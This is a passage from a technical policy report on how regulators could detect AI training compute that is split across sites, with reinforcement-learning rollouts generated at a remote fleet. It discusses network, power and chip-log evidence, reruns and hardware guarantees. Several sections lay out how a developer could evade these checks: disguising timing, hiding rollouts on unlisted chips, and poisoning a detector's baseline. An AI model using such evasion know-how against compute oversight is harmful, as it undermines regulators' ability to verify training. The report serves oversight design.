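| Weight deltas, sent to each cluster | 69 terabytes | 13 megabytes per second |
| Full weights instead of deltas | 3,460 terabytes | 670 megabytes per second |

These rates are ordinary for a data centre. Fifteen megabytes per second is enough for about 25 high-definition video streams at 5 megabits per second each. If the suspect site really served a chatbot at the same speed, it would send out about 8 megabytes of text per second, assuming four characters per token.

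Published measurements support the order of magnitude. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026), a Microsoft report on a 4-billion-parameter model that operates a desktop computer, gives an average of 2.44 gigabytes of compressed rollout data and 136 million tokens per update, or about 18 bytes per token. At that size, the example run's rollouts would return at 35 megabytes per second. The comparison is rough because Microsoft's data includes screenshots, and its token count includes earlier parts of a session that the trainer reads again.

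Microsoft's remote machines ran only the desktops, while text generation and weight sync stayed inside the trainer's cluster. The link therefore carried rollout data from a site that had generated none of the text, so an inspector would need to compare traffic records with the chips at each end.

Traffic volume is most useful for ruling sites out. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 17 bits, so the 2.5 trillion kept tokens would need about 5 terabytes before compression. A site that sent only a few hundred gigabytes in 60 days almost certainly didn't supply those tokens over the network.

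A large volume of traffic between the two sites can't confirm that they are used for the same training run, because backups and customer traffic can reach the same rates and encryption hides the contents. Traffic volume is also a poor measure of the fleet's compute. If the fleet drops unwanted rollouts before sending the rest, the traffic won't reflect the 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to generate them. The volume also depends on the format, since a fleet that returns the list of experts used for each token, as Composer 2's did, can send over 100 times as many bytes per token.

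Timing could provide stronger evidence. Every five minutes the trainer uploads a delta, and soon afterwards each cluster in the fleet downloads a file of the same size. Over 60 days this happens 17,280 times, which would be hard to explain as coincidence. But a developer could easily hide the pattern by spreading each download evenly over five minutes. The fleet would then use slightly older weights, which asynchronous training can usually tolerate.

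If the sites exchange files through shared storage, as Composer 2's did with weight deltas, the storage company's records of who uploaded and downloaded each file would be more useful than traffic totals. Those records could show two supposedly unrelated customers repeatedly exchanging files through the same storage area, which would give the inspector a specific connection to ask about.

### Why a bandwidth limit would do little

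A regulator could instead try to prevent remote rollouts by limiting the bandwidth between sites. As Heim, Fist and colleagues explain, the revoked US order of 2023 required companies to report clusters with networking above 100 gigabits per second and a capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second. In the example run, rollouts and deltas for one remote cluster together need 0.23 gigabits per second, less than 1/400 of that networking threshold.

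Pre-training across two sites normally needs much more bandwidth than rollouts do. The gradients for the example run's model take up about 200 gigabytes. If the sites exchange them after every ten-second training step, each site has to send 160 gigabits per second. Synchronising every 500 steps, as in the example from Kryś and colleagues, reduces the average to 0.32 gigabits per second. This is close to what rollouts need, but synchronising less often lowers model quality somewhat.

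A stricter limit would still affect pre-training more than reinforcement learning. At 0.1 gigabits per second, exchanging 200 gigabytes takes 4.4 hours. Sites that synchronise every 500 steps would compute for 83 minutes between exchanges, so they would do useful work only 24% of the time unless they compressed the data or kept computing during the exchange. Sending a 4-gigabyte weight delta takes just over five minutes, and the fleet can keep generating rollouts during the transfer. The kept rollouts also fit within the limit.

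A developer could also reduce the traffic by dividing the fleet among more sites, so that each returns fewer rollouts, or by updating the fleet's weights less often. If the run used a single batch of rollouts, as in one of Tian and colleagues' tests, the fleet would need no new weights after the start. The developer could then put all 80 terabytes of the example run's rollouts on four large hard drives and send them by courier. A network limit strict enough to stop a more conventional fleet would probably also disrupt ordinary service to customers.

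The limit would mainly rule out sending full weights at every step, which developers can do inside a cluster. In *Large-Scale Sharded Weight Transfer with Ray Direct Transport (RDT) in vLLM*, Hao, Hegde and colleagues describe a test that moved 7.9 terabytes of weights for the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 from 256 training chips to 128 inference chips in 7.5 seconds, or 1,049 gigabytes per second. A remote fleet that receives deltas doesn't need that speed.

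### How rollouts differ from customer requests

Chip counts and traffic volumes don't show whether a site is serving customers or generating rollouts. Gholipour and colleagues list five differences between the two workloads, although both often run on the same software. They use the list to explain why methods for serving customers faster don't always work for rollouts, but it also suggests what an inspector could look for.

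How much an outside provider can observe depends on the service it sells. A company that only rents out machines can monitor power use, network traffic and perhaps how busy the chips are. A company that runs the model for its customer, as Fireworks AI did for Cursor, also handles the prompts and weights.

| Feature of rollouts | Who could observe it | Innocent workloads that share it |
|---|---|---|
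| The trainer controls when tasks arrive | The company running the model, from request times and accounts | Evaluations, batch services, synthetic data generation |
| Completing the batch matters more than answering each request quickly | A machine owner, if chip use falls toward the end of each batch | Evaluations, batch services |
| The same tasks recur, often with several attempts each | Only a company that can examine the prompts | Evaluations, synthetic data with several answers per prompt |
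| The weights change after each update | The company running the model; a network operator might notice regular downloads | Evaluations of new checkpoints |
| The trainer needs each token's probability | The company running the model, if its software returns the probabilities | Some evaluations, data for distillation |

Arrival times and batch completion are weaker evidence of a link between the two sites when the fleet runs asynchronously, because it works continuously and has no idle period at the end of a batch. The evidence is weaker still when rollouts run on idle serving chips, as Cursor's did, because the same site can serve customers during the day and generate rollouts at night.

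Changing weights are the best evidence in the list, since most customer products and synthetic data projects use one version of a model for much longer than five minutes. The main exception is when a developer tests every new checkpoint. These tests can share all five features, especially if the model attempts each question several times.

Token counts can help distinguish evaluations from rollouts. In the example run, the fleet generates about 580 million tokens for each version of the weights. An evaluation with 1,000 questions, 16 attempts at each and 10,000 tokens per attempt would use 160 million. The developer would have to run more than three such evaluations every five minutes for two months to account for the fleet's output. That much testing is implausible, but a smaller or slower fleet could be harder to distinguish from a thorough evaluation program.

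The European Commission's rule counts compute used to generate synthetic data unless the data is public, so attributing a fleet's activity to synthetic data generation does not necessarily exempt it. An inspector applying the rule needs to know whether the text was for training, but not whether the weights changed while the fleet was generating it.

### Classifying workloads from power

Researchers have also tried to identify workloads from physical measurements, which an inspector could collect without access to the prompts. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples. The chip ran 17 open language models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. A classifier sorted the samples into training, inference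 and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models absent from its training data.

Training was recognizable mainly because of the optimizer update, the step that changes the weights. Memory speed limits this step, so the chip's arithmetic units are used less and power dips briefly. A rollout fleet never performs this step. Gargiulo and Kulp had no class for rollouts, and a classifier like theirs would probably label a fleet as inference. That label would be correct, but it wouldn't help the inspector decide whether the inference was part of a training run.

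The method could still confirm that a declared trainer is training, or find updates at a site whose owner claims only to serve customers. Operators can make training harder to recognize, but the disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed it by 28% to 69%. A developer with separate trainer and fleet sites wouldn't need to disguise the fleet, because its chips already behave like serving chips.

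Gargiulo and Kulp also summarize a study by Rahman and Tajdari, who read the chip's own sensors once per second and reliably detected language-model training when the operator was honest. These readings require no extra equipment, but an operator could replace them with a recording from an approved workload. An external probe avoids that problem but requires access to the building and probably continuous supervision. Both approaches need more testing on other hardware, and Gargiulo and Kulp used only one chip.

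Some older results are even weaker evidence about rollouts. Heim, Fist and colleagues cite a classifier that reached 95% accuracy across ten AI model architectures, using a dataset of over 3,000 workloads. They caution that researchers mostly ran the workloads themselves on a few kinds of hardware, whereas real customers would vary more. They also think a 5% error rate may be too high if each error could lead to a report to a regulator.

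Measuring the power draw of a whole data centre would be less intrusive than putting a probe on each chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) presents a detector that uses readings from a meter outside the chips, and tests it on modelled power traces of training, fine-tuning and inference. A detector for rollouts would have to look for other patterns, such as short pauses when the fleet loads new weights. A site could avoid a simultaneous pause by updating its servers at different times.

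In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) propose that an inspector check the code while a chip runs an approved model and record the chip's power use as a baseline. Later, the inspector would check only that the power use still matched. This would probably fail to detect rollouts, because the customer could use the approved model as the policy. Training would change the model's weights, but the chip would still perform the same kinds of operations and could draw nearly the same power.

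### Getting the records from both sites

The inspector's task is much easier if one cloud company owns both sites, because that company can compare the sites' accounts, traffic and operating times. If different companies own them, someone has to combine the companies' records. Heim, Fist and colleagues suggest a secure system for sharing such data, but warn that it could expose trade secrets or raise competition concerns.

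They also argue that thresholds discourage developers from splitting runs. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last, so a developer would have to spread training over more than ten providers to keep each one's share below a threshold set near the compute used for current models. That argument does not cover the example run, which is only slightly above 10²⁵ FLOP, because moving its rollouts to one other provider leaves 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the declared site.

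In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Egan and Heim propose that cloud companies identify customers that rent enough compute to develop frontier models. Their proposal does not cover compute for large-scale deployment. If regulators applied that exclusion to every machine that runs inference, the cloud company renting out the rollout fleet at the second site might never have to identify its customer.

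Location is another obstacle for the EU. Erben and colleagues estimate that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would need help from other governments or would have to enforce its rules abroad. They suggest that developers could instead voluntarily ask their cloud companies for records to prove compliance. This could confirm the size of a declared fleet, but a developer hiding a fleet would have no reason to request its records.

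Cloud records are also less reliable when the developer owns the data centres. Heim, Fist and colleagues warn that such a company has an incentive to conceal its own violations, and they recommend whistleblower programs or direct inspections. An employee could report a hidden fleet even if its power use and traffic looked ordinary. Without such a report, the inspector would need evidence from the chips.

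## Linking the two sites from chip logs and repeated computation

Cloud and power records can show that two sites might belong to one run, but not which model either site held in memory. Chips could record this information. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips log traces of the models they train, so that an inspector can later check whether the developer's account explains the traces. The proposal assumes the developer will break a rule only if it can still appear to comply.

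### Shavit's scheme for training runs

The scheme has four steps:

1. **Logging.** At random moments, a chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the chip and copies the weights in its memory to the developer's storage. It also computes a hash of the copy and keeps it where only the firmware can write. If the moments were predictable, the developer could swap in false weights beforehand.
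2. **Transcript.** The developer stores the run's settings, random seed, training data in order and intermediate checkpoints. The inspector receives only hashes of these files.
3. **Rerun.** The inspector picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and repeats the updates between them. The result has to come close to the second checkpoint, but an exact match is not required because hardware noise makes repeated runs drift apart.
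4. **Chip inspection.** The inspector draws chips at random from a directory of all chips and their owners, reads their hashes and looks for signs of tampering.

A single snapshot of a model's weights can expose a hidden training run. The training settings, random seed and data almost entirely determine the weights, so a developer would struggle to construct a false training transcript that ends in the same weights.

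The inspector needs to examine only a sample of the chips. Let q be the share of chips in the directory that took part in the run, f the average number of snapshots per chip per day, and D the run's length in days. Inspecting one chip then detects the run with probability q(1 − e^(−fD)). If the inspector samples chips once, at the end of the run, detecting the run with probability p requires log(1 − p) / log(1 − q(1 − e^(−fD))) chips.

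Suppose the directory lists 100,000 chips, including the example run's 3,900 fleet chips and 970 trainer chips. With Shavit's values of one snapshot every ten days and a 90% chance of detection, the inspector must sample about 58 chips to find one from the fleet and 237 to find one from the trainer, which has fewer chips.

Shavit guarantees detection only for runs at least twice as large as the limit, because a snapshot taken before training reaches the limit does not prove that training continued past it. The example run exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP by only 15%, so the inspector would have to aim for a lower figure and examine more chips.

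The rerun is the least developed step. It comes from research on "proof of learning", a way for a developer to show that it trained a model. Other researchers have forged transcripts that passed the original test. Shavit's inspector faces a harder problem, because the developer knows the true transcript and may use more compute on a forgery than the run itself took. Shavit leaves a secure method as an open problem.

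### What reinforcement learning adds

To make forgery harder, Shavit suggests that the developer hash its training data before the run starts. He says it is not obvious how to do this for reinforcement learning, where the data does not yet exist at that point. Hashing each batch of rollouts just before the trainer uses it would be a partial substitute.

If the developer also stores the rewards and token probabilities, the inspector can repeat an update much as in pre-training. The example run updates the weights every five minutes, and each update covers about 145 million kept tokens and takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 80 GPU-hours. A successful rerun shows that training on these rollouts produced the next version of the weights from the previous one, but not where the rollouts came from or how many others the fleet discarded.

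The allowance for hardware noise is also a bigger problem than in pre-training, because consecutive versions of a policy differ so little that a check with a loose tolerance could pass an update made with different rollouts.

To check a rollout's origin, the inspector has to regenerate it with the right version of the weights, the prompt and the recorded tool results, and even then the text may differ. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and produced 80 different answers. The answers differed because rounding can vary, even with the number of requests in a batch, and once one token changes, everything after it can change too.

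### Repeating inference

Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, works despite these differences. Many inference programs pick a token by adding a random number to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. If the developer records the seed that produced the random numbers, the inspector can reproduce them. The inspector then runs the finished text through the model in one pass and checks whether the model would have picked the same token at each position. Each check uses the recorded text up to that position, so one mismatch does not affect later checks.

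Over 98% of tokens matched in honest runs. When the provider had secretly used a 4-bit version of the model, Token-DiFR could detect it almost perfectly from 300 tokens. It needed a few thousand tokens when the honest runs came from different types of GPU, and for one mixture-of-experts model a small change in the sampling settings remained hard to detect. Token-DiFR requires no extra computation from the provider and, unlike TOPLOC, can also detect text generated by another model.

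Like TOPLOC, however, it might fail to tell neighbouring versions of a policy apart. An exact rerun would be more reliable. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that repeated inference gave identical results, down to the last bit, if these conditions stayed the same:

- the type of GPU;
- the weights, in the format the chips used;
- the way the software divided the model among GPUs;
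- all software versions;
- the batch size at each pass through the model.

The main exception was software that finishes parallel additions in an unpredictable order, which Cankaya found only with some integer formats. Only the batch size changes constantly during operation, and recording it takes one number per pass. The developer could store a hash of one late intermediate result for each rollout, and the inspector would recompute the hash and check that it matches.

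Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the GPU's rounding on ordinary processors. In tests on parts of a 4-billion-parameter model, its results matched those of four types of Nvidia GPU bit for bit. It does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, other manufacturers' chips or the backward pass in training. As with TOPLOC, rollouts that switch weights midway would need extra records.

The inspector can limit the computation needed by checking a random sample of records. If a fraction p of the records is false, k random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With 3,200 checks, the inspector has a 96% chance of finding a problem that affects one record in 1,000. For the example run, recomputing 3,200 rollouts of 10,000 tokens each would take 6.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about 18 GPU-hours at the fleet's speed. The same work on ordinary processors would occupy 46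 large server processors for a day or more, given Cankaya's assumed speed and at least tenfold overhead.

### A scheme for linking the sites

These published parts can be combined into a scheme for reinforcement learning. The combination is a construction and would need testing as a whole:

1. After each update, the trainer computes a fingerprint of the new weights, meaning a hash of them in the format the fleet will use. It sends this to the inspector with a hash of the rollouts used in the update.
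2. Each serving chip logs the fingerprint of the weights it loads. Its firmware also takes random snapshots, so that the software can't log one model and run another. Shavit notes that snapshots could cover inference too.
3. Each rollout's record contains the trainer's fingerprint, the chip's signed log entry, the seed, the batch sizes, the tool results and the number of tokens.
4. The inspector matches the fingerprints, then reruns a random sample of rollouts to check their origin and length.

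Matching fingerprints would be strong evidence because nobody can know a version's fingerprint before the trainer produces that version. If a supposed chatbot site keeps loading weights that the trainer finished minutes earlier, the sites are almost certainly exchanging models. A site that evaluates every checkpoint would produce the same matches, but its answers would not appear in the hashed training batches.

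If each chip took one snapshot every ten days, the example run's fleet would produce 23,400 snapshots in 60 days, while the run would produce 17,280 versions of the weights. About a quarter of the versions would not appear in any snapshot, but the rest would be more than enough to link the sites.

The fingerprints match only if both sites hash the same data. The fleet may store the weights in a format with fewer bits than the trainer uses, and it may divide the model differently among its chips. The trainer would then have to convert and divide its weights as the fleet does before hashing them. Miahi and Belilovsky's weight sync already does part of this for 16-bit models.

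The developer would also need to archive the model versions and rollouts. If it stored the full weights every 25 updates and weight deltas in between, the example run's versions would take up about 205 terabytes, and its rollouts another 80.

### Genuine rollouts and missing rollouts

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking that declared work is accurate from checking that no undeclared work exists. Rerunning a sample of rollouts does only the first, because it can't find rollouts the developer left off its list.

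To find omissions, the inspector can instead sample chip time by picking a random chip and moment and asking for the matching record. If the example run's developer declared only the rollouts that its trainer kept, about three-quarters of the fleet's working time would have no record, and checking two random moments would have a 94% chance of revealing a gap. If records for only 1% of the time were missing, the inspector would need to check about 300 moments for a 95% chance.

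A developer with unlisted chips could cheat more effectively by generating all the rollouts there, picking out the useful ones, and regenerating only those on declared chips with the same seeds. Every record would be genuine, but the declared total would fall to 10²⁵ FLOP. To prevent this, a rule could require a formula that assigns a prompt and seed to each number in a sequence, similar to the one that chose problems in INTELLECT-2, and a record for every number. Missing numbers would then count as discarded rollouts. The developer could still use the unlisted chips beforehand to choose which problems enter the sequence. A fixed sequence would also be awkward for trainers that adapt their tasks during a run.

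| What the developer hides | Declared total in FLOP | Evidence that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The whole fleet, on listed chips | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | Snapshots that match the trainer's fingerprints |
| Discarded rollouts, on listed chips | 1.00 × 10²⁵ | Chip time without a matching record |
| The whole fleet, on unlisted chips | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | Kept rollouts without a signed chip entry |
| Discarded rollouts, on unlisted chips | 1.00 × 10²⁵ | Gaps in the numbered sequence |

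Baker and colleagues warn that a small violation in declared work and another in undeclared work can add up to a large one. They suggest a safety margin, such as halving the threshold for both kinds of work. With a limit of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the example run's declared 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would already attract scrutiny.

Another approach is to account for all of a site's capacity. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes secure devices that issue receipts for each workload. If the receipts add up to the data centre's total capacity, none is left for an undeclared training run. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes a similar argument for sites that keep verifiable records of nearly all their work.

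This is harder for a rollout fleet because the fleet uses little of its capacity. In the example run, the receipts would account for only 10% of the fleet's capacity. The inspector would need a good estimate of the highest speed each workload can reach, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem. A second, hidden job could also use some of the spare arithmetic capacity.

### Certifying a site as inference-only

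An inspector could ask sites that claim only to serve customers to prove that they do no training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a method that records a chip's electric current during permitted work, then flags anything that looks different, so it needs no examples of cheating. Kimpson measured one Nvidia H200 for 23.4 hours as it ran a small model with 168 million parameters.

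The method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, usually within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on a single chip. At that rate, 3,900 chips would produce over 10,000 false alarms a day.

An operator could weaken the method by running some training while the inspector makes the initial recording, which sets the alarm threshold. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 used to set the threshold, the method stopped detecting one kind of hidden training and gave no sign of failure. It still caught ordinary, undisguised training, so testing it with that would not have revealed the problem.

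Other methods have similar gaps or high overhead. Kimpson reports that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier reached 98% accuracy across nine types of GPU but detected only 43% of training when it was disguised in one particular way. According to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), WAVE identifies inference with 87% to 93% accuracy but adds 1,200% to 5,300% overhead. The measurements in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) work without trusted firmware, but they indicate how heavily a chip is used, which is not enough to establish what it is used for.

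More accurate detectors would not solve the main problem, because a rollout fleet runs only inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns more generally that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation.

A useful certificate would therefore have to cover which weights a site runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests restricting chips to models that an international authority has approved. This restriction has the same gap as a treaty rule that allows only registered versions, since a developer could still generate one large batch from an approved starting model.

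### How ready the hardware is

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that could sign certificates stating the size of a workload and the hours the chip was active. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that a trustworthy device needs an accurate clock, protection against tampering and secure communication with other devices. The linking scheme needs all three because the inspector must compare timestamps in logs from different sites.

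Some of the components already exist. Secure boot is meant to ensure that a chip starts only with approved system software. Confidential Computing lets several parties run an agreed program on encrypted data without seeing one another's data. Nvidia, Google, Huawei and other companies have built or announced versions of it. But Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, expected attackers to be able to break the versions available in 2025. They thought inspectors could not rely on checks built into chips, or on external devices, until research had made substantial progress. The broader framework for proving that certain operations did not happen was still at an early design stage in 2026, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

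A network device could avoid some of the problems with chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway that hashes everything entering or leaving a data centre. The inspector can later challenge the developer to produce the data behind any hash and show which declared work it belonged to. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The gateway is still only a design, and it assumes physical monitoring to ensure that no data bypasses it.

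The best place for this gateway would be the trainer's site, because all rollouts from outside would have to pass through it. The developer would then have to account for them even if the inspector had never found the fleet. The gateway would not record rollouts that the fleet discarded before sending the rest, but it would record all of them if rollouts were discarded only after reaching the trainer.

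### What the logs would expose

An inspector who could read all these records would have the developer's weights, training tasks and methods. If the developer trains on live use, as Cursor does, the rollouts also contain customers' prompts and code. A leak of these records could do more harm than the violation the inspector was looking for.

Shavit's remedy is to give the inspector only hashes at first. For the reruns, the developer brings the original files to a trusted cluster, a small group of machines that both sides have checked and that have no outside connection. The cluster reports only whether the files match the hashes and pass the tests. Cankaya's program might make it easier to agree on such a cluster, because the inspector would not need the same GPUs as the developer.

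The gateway also sends the inspector only hashes, and a passive splitter in the optical fibre lets the developer see everything the inspector receives. But the developer has to keep the original data for as long as the inspector may ask for it, which could conflict with promises to delete customers' data.

Zero-knowledge proofs, such as zkLLM's, would let a developer prove that it ran the right model without revealing the data, but they are far too slow for rollouts.

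Developers may have their own reasons to accept reruns. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, use seed-based checks on an isolated server to catch an attacker who hides stolen weights in a model's answers. They estimate that the checks would increase the time needed to steal a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days. The checks' false-positive rate is unclear because the abstract implies 1% and the list of contributions implies 0.01%. The checks can also find faults in the inference software.

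### Chips outside the directory

All these checks work best if the inspector knows about every chip that could have generated rollouts. Shavit would build a directory of these chips from the supply chain, because fewer than two dozen factories could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023. For a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP in a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimates that inspectors would have to examine 232,000 chips a year. That would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

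The estimate assumes that the chips are listed and keep reliable logs. Companies had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, many without the necessary security features, and governments may not be able to find them all. Shavit would also exempt consumer chips and some chips for education and small research projects. These gaps matter most for rollouts, which a developer could generate on older or consumer hardware that would be impractical for the trainer.

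The trainer's records limit how useful such a hidden fleet can be. If each kept rollout needs a signed entry from a listed chip, the trainer can't use rollouts from unlisted chips unless a listed chip regenerates them. An inspector who verifies the trainer's transcript also knows how many tokens the trainer kept, and can calculate the minimum compute needed to generate them. But no record at the trainer can show rollouts that unlisted chips generated and deleted.
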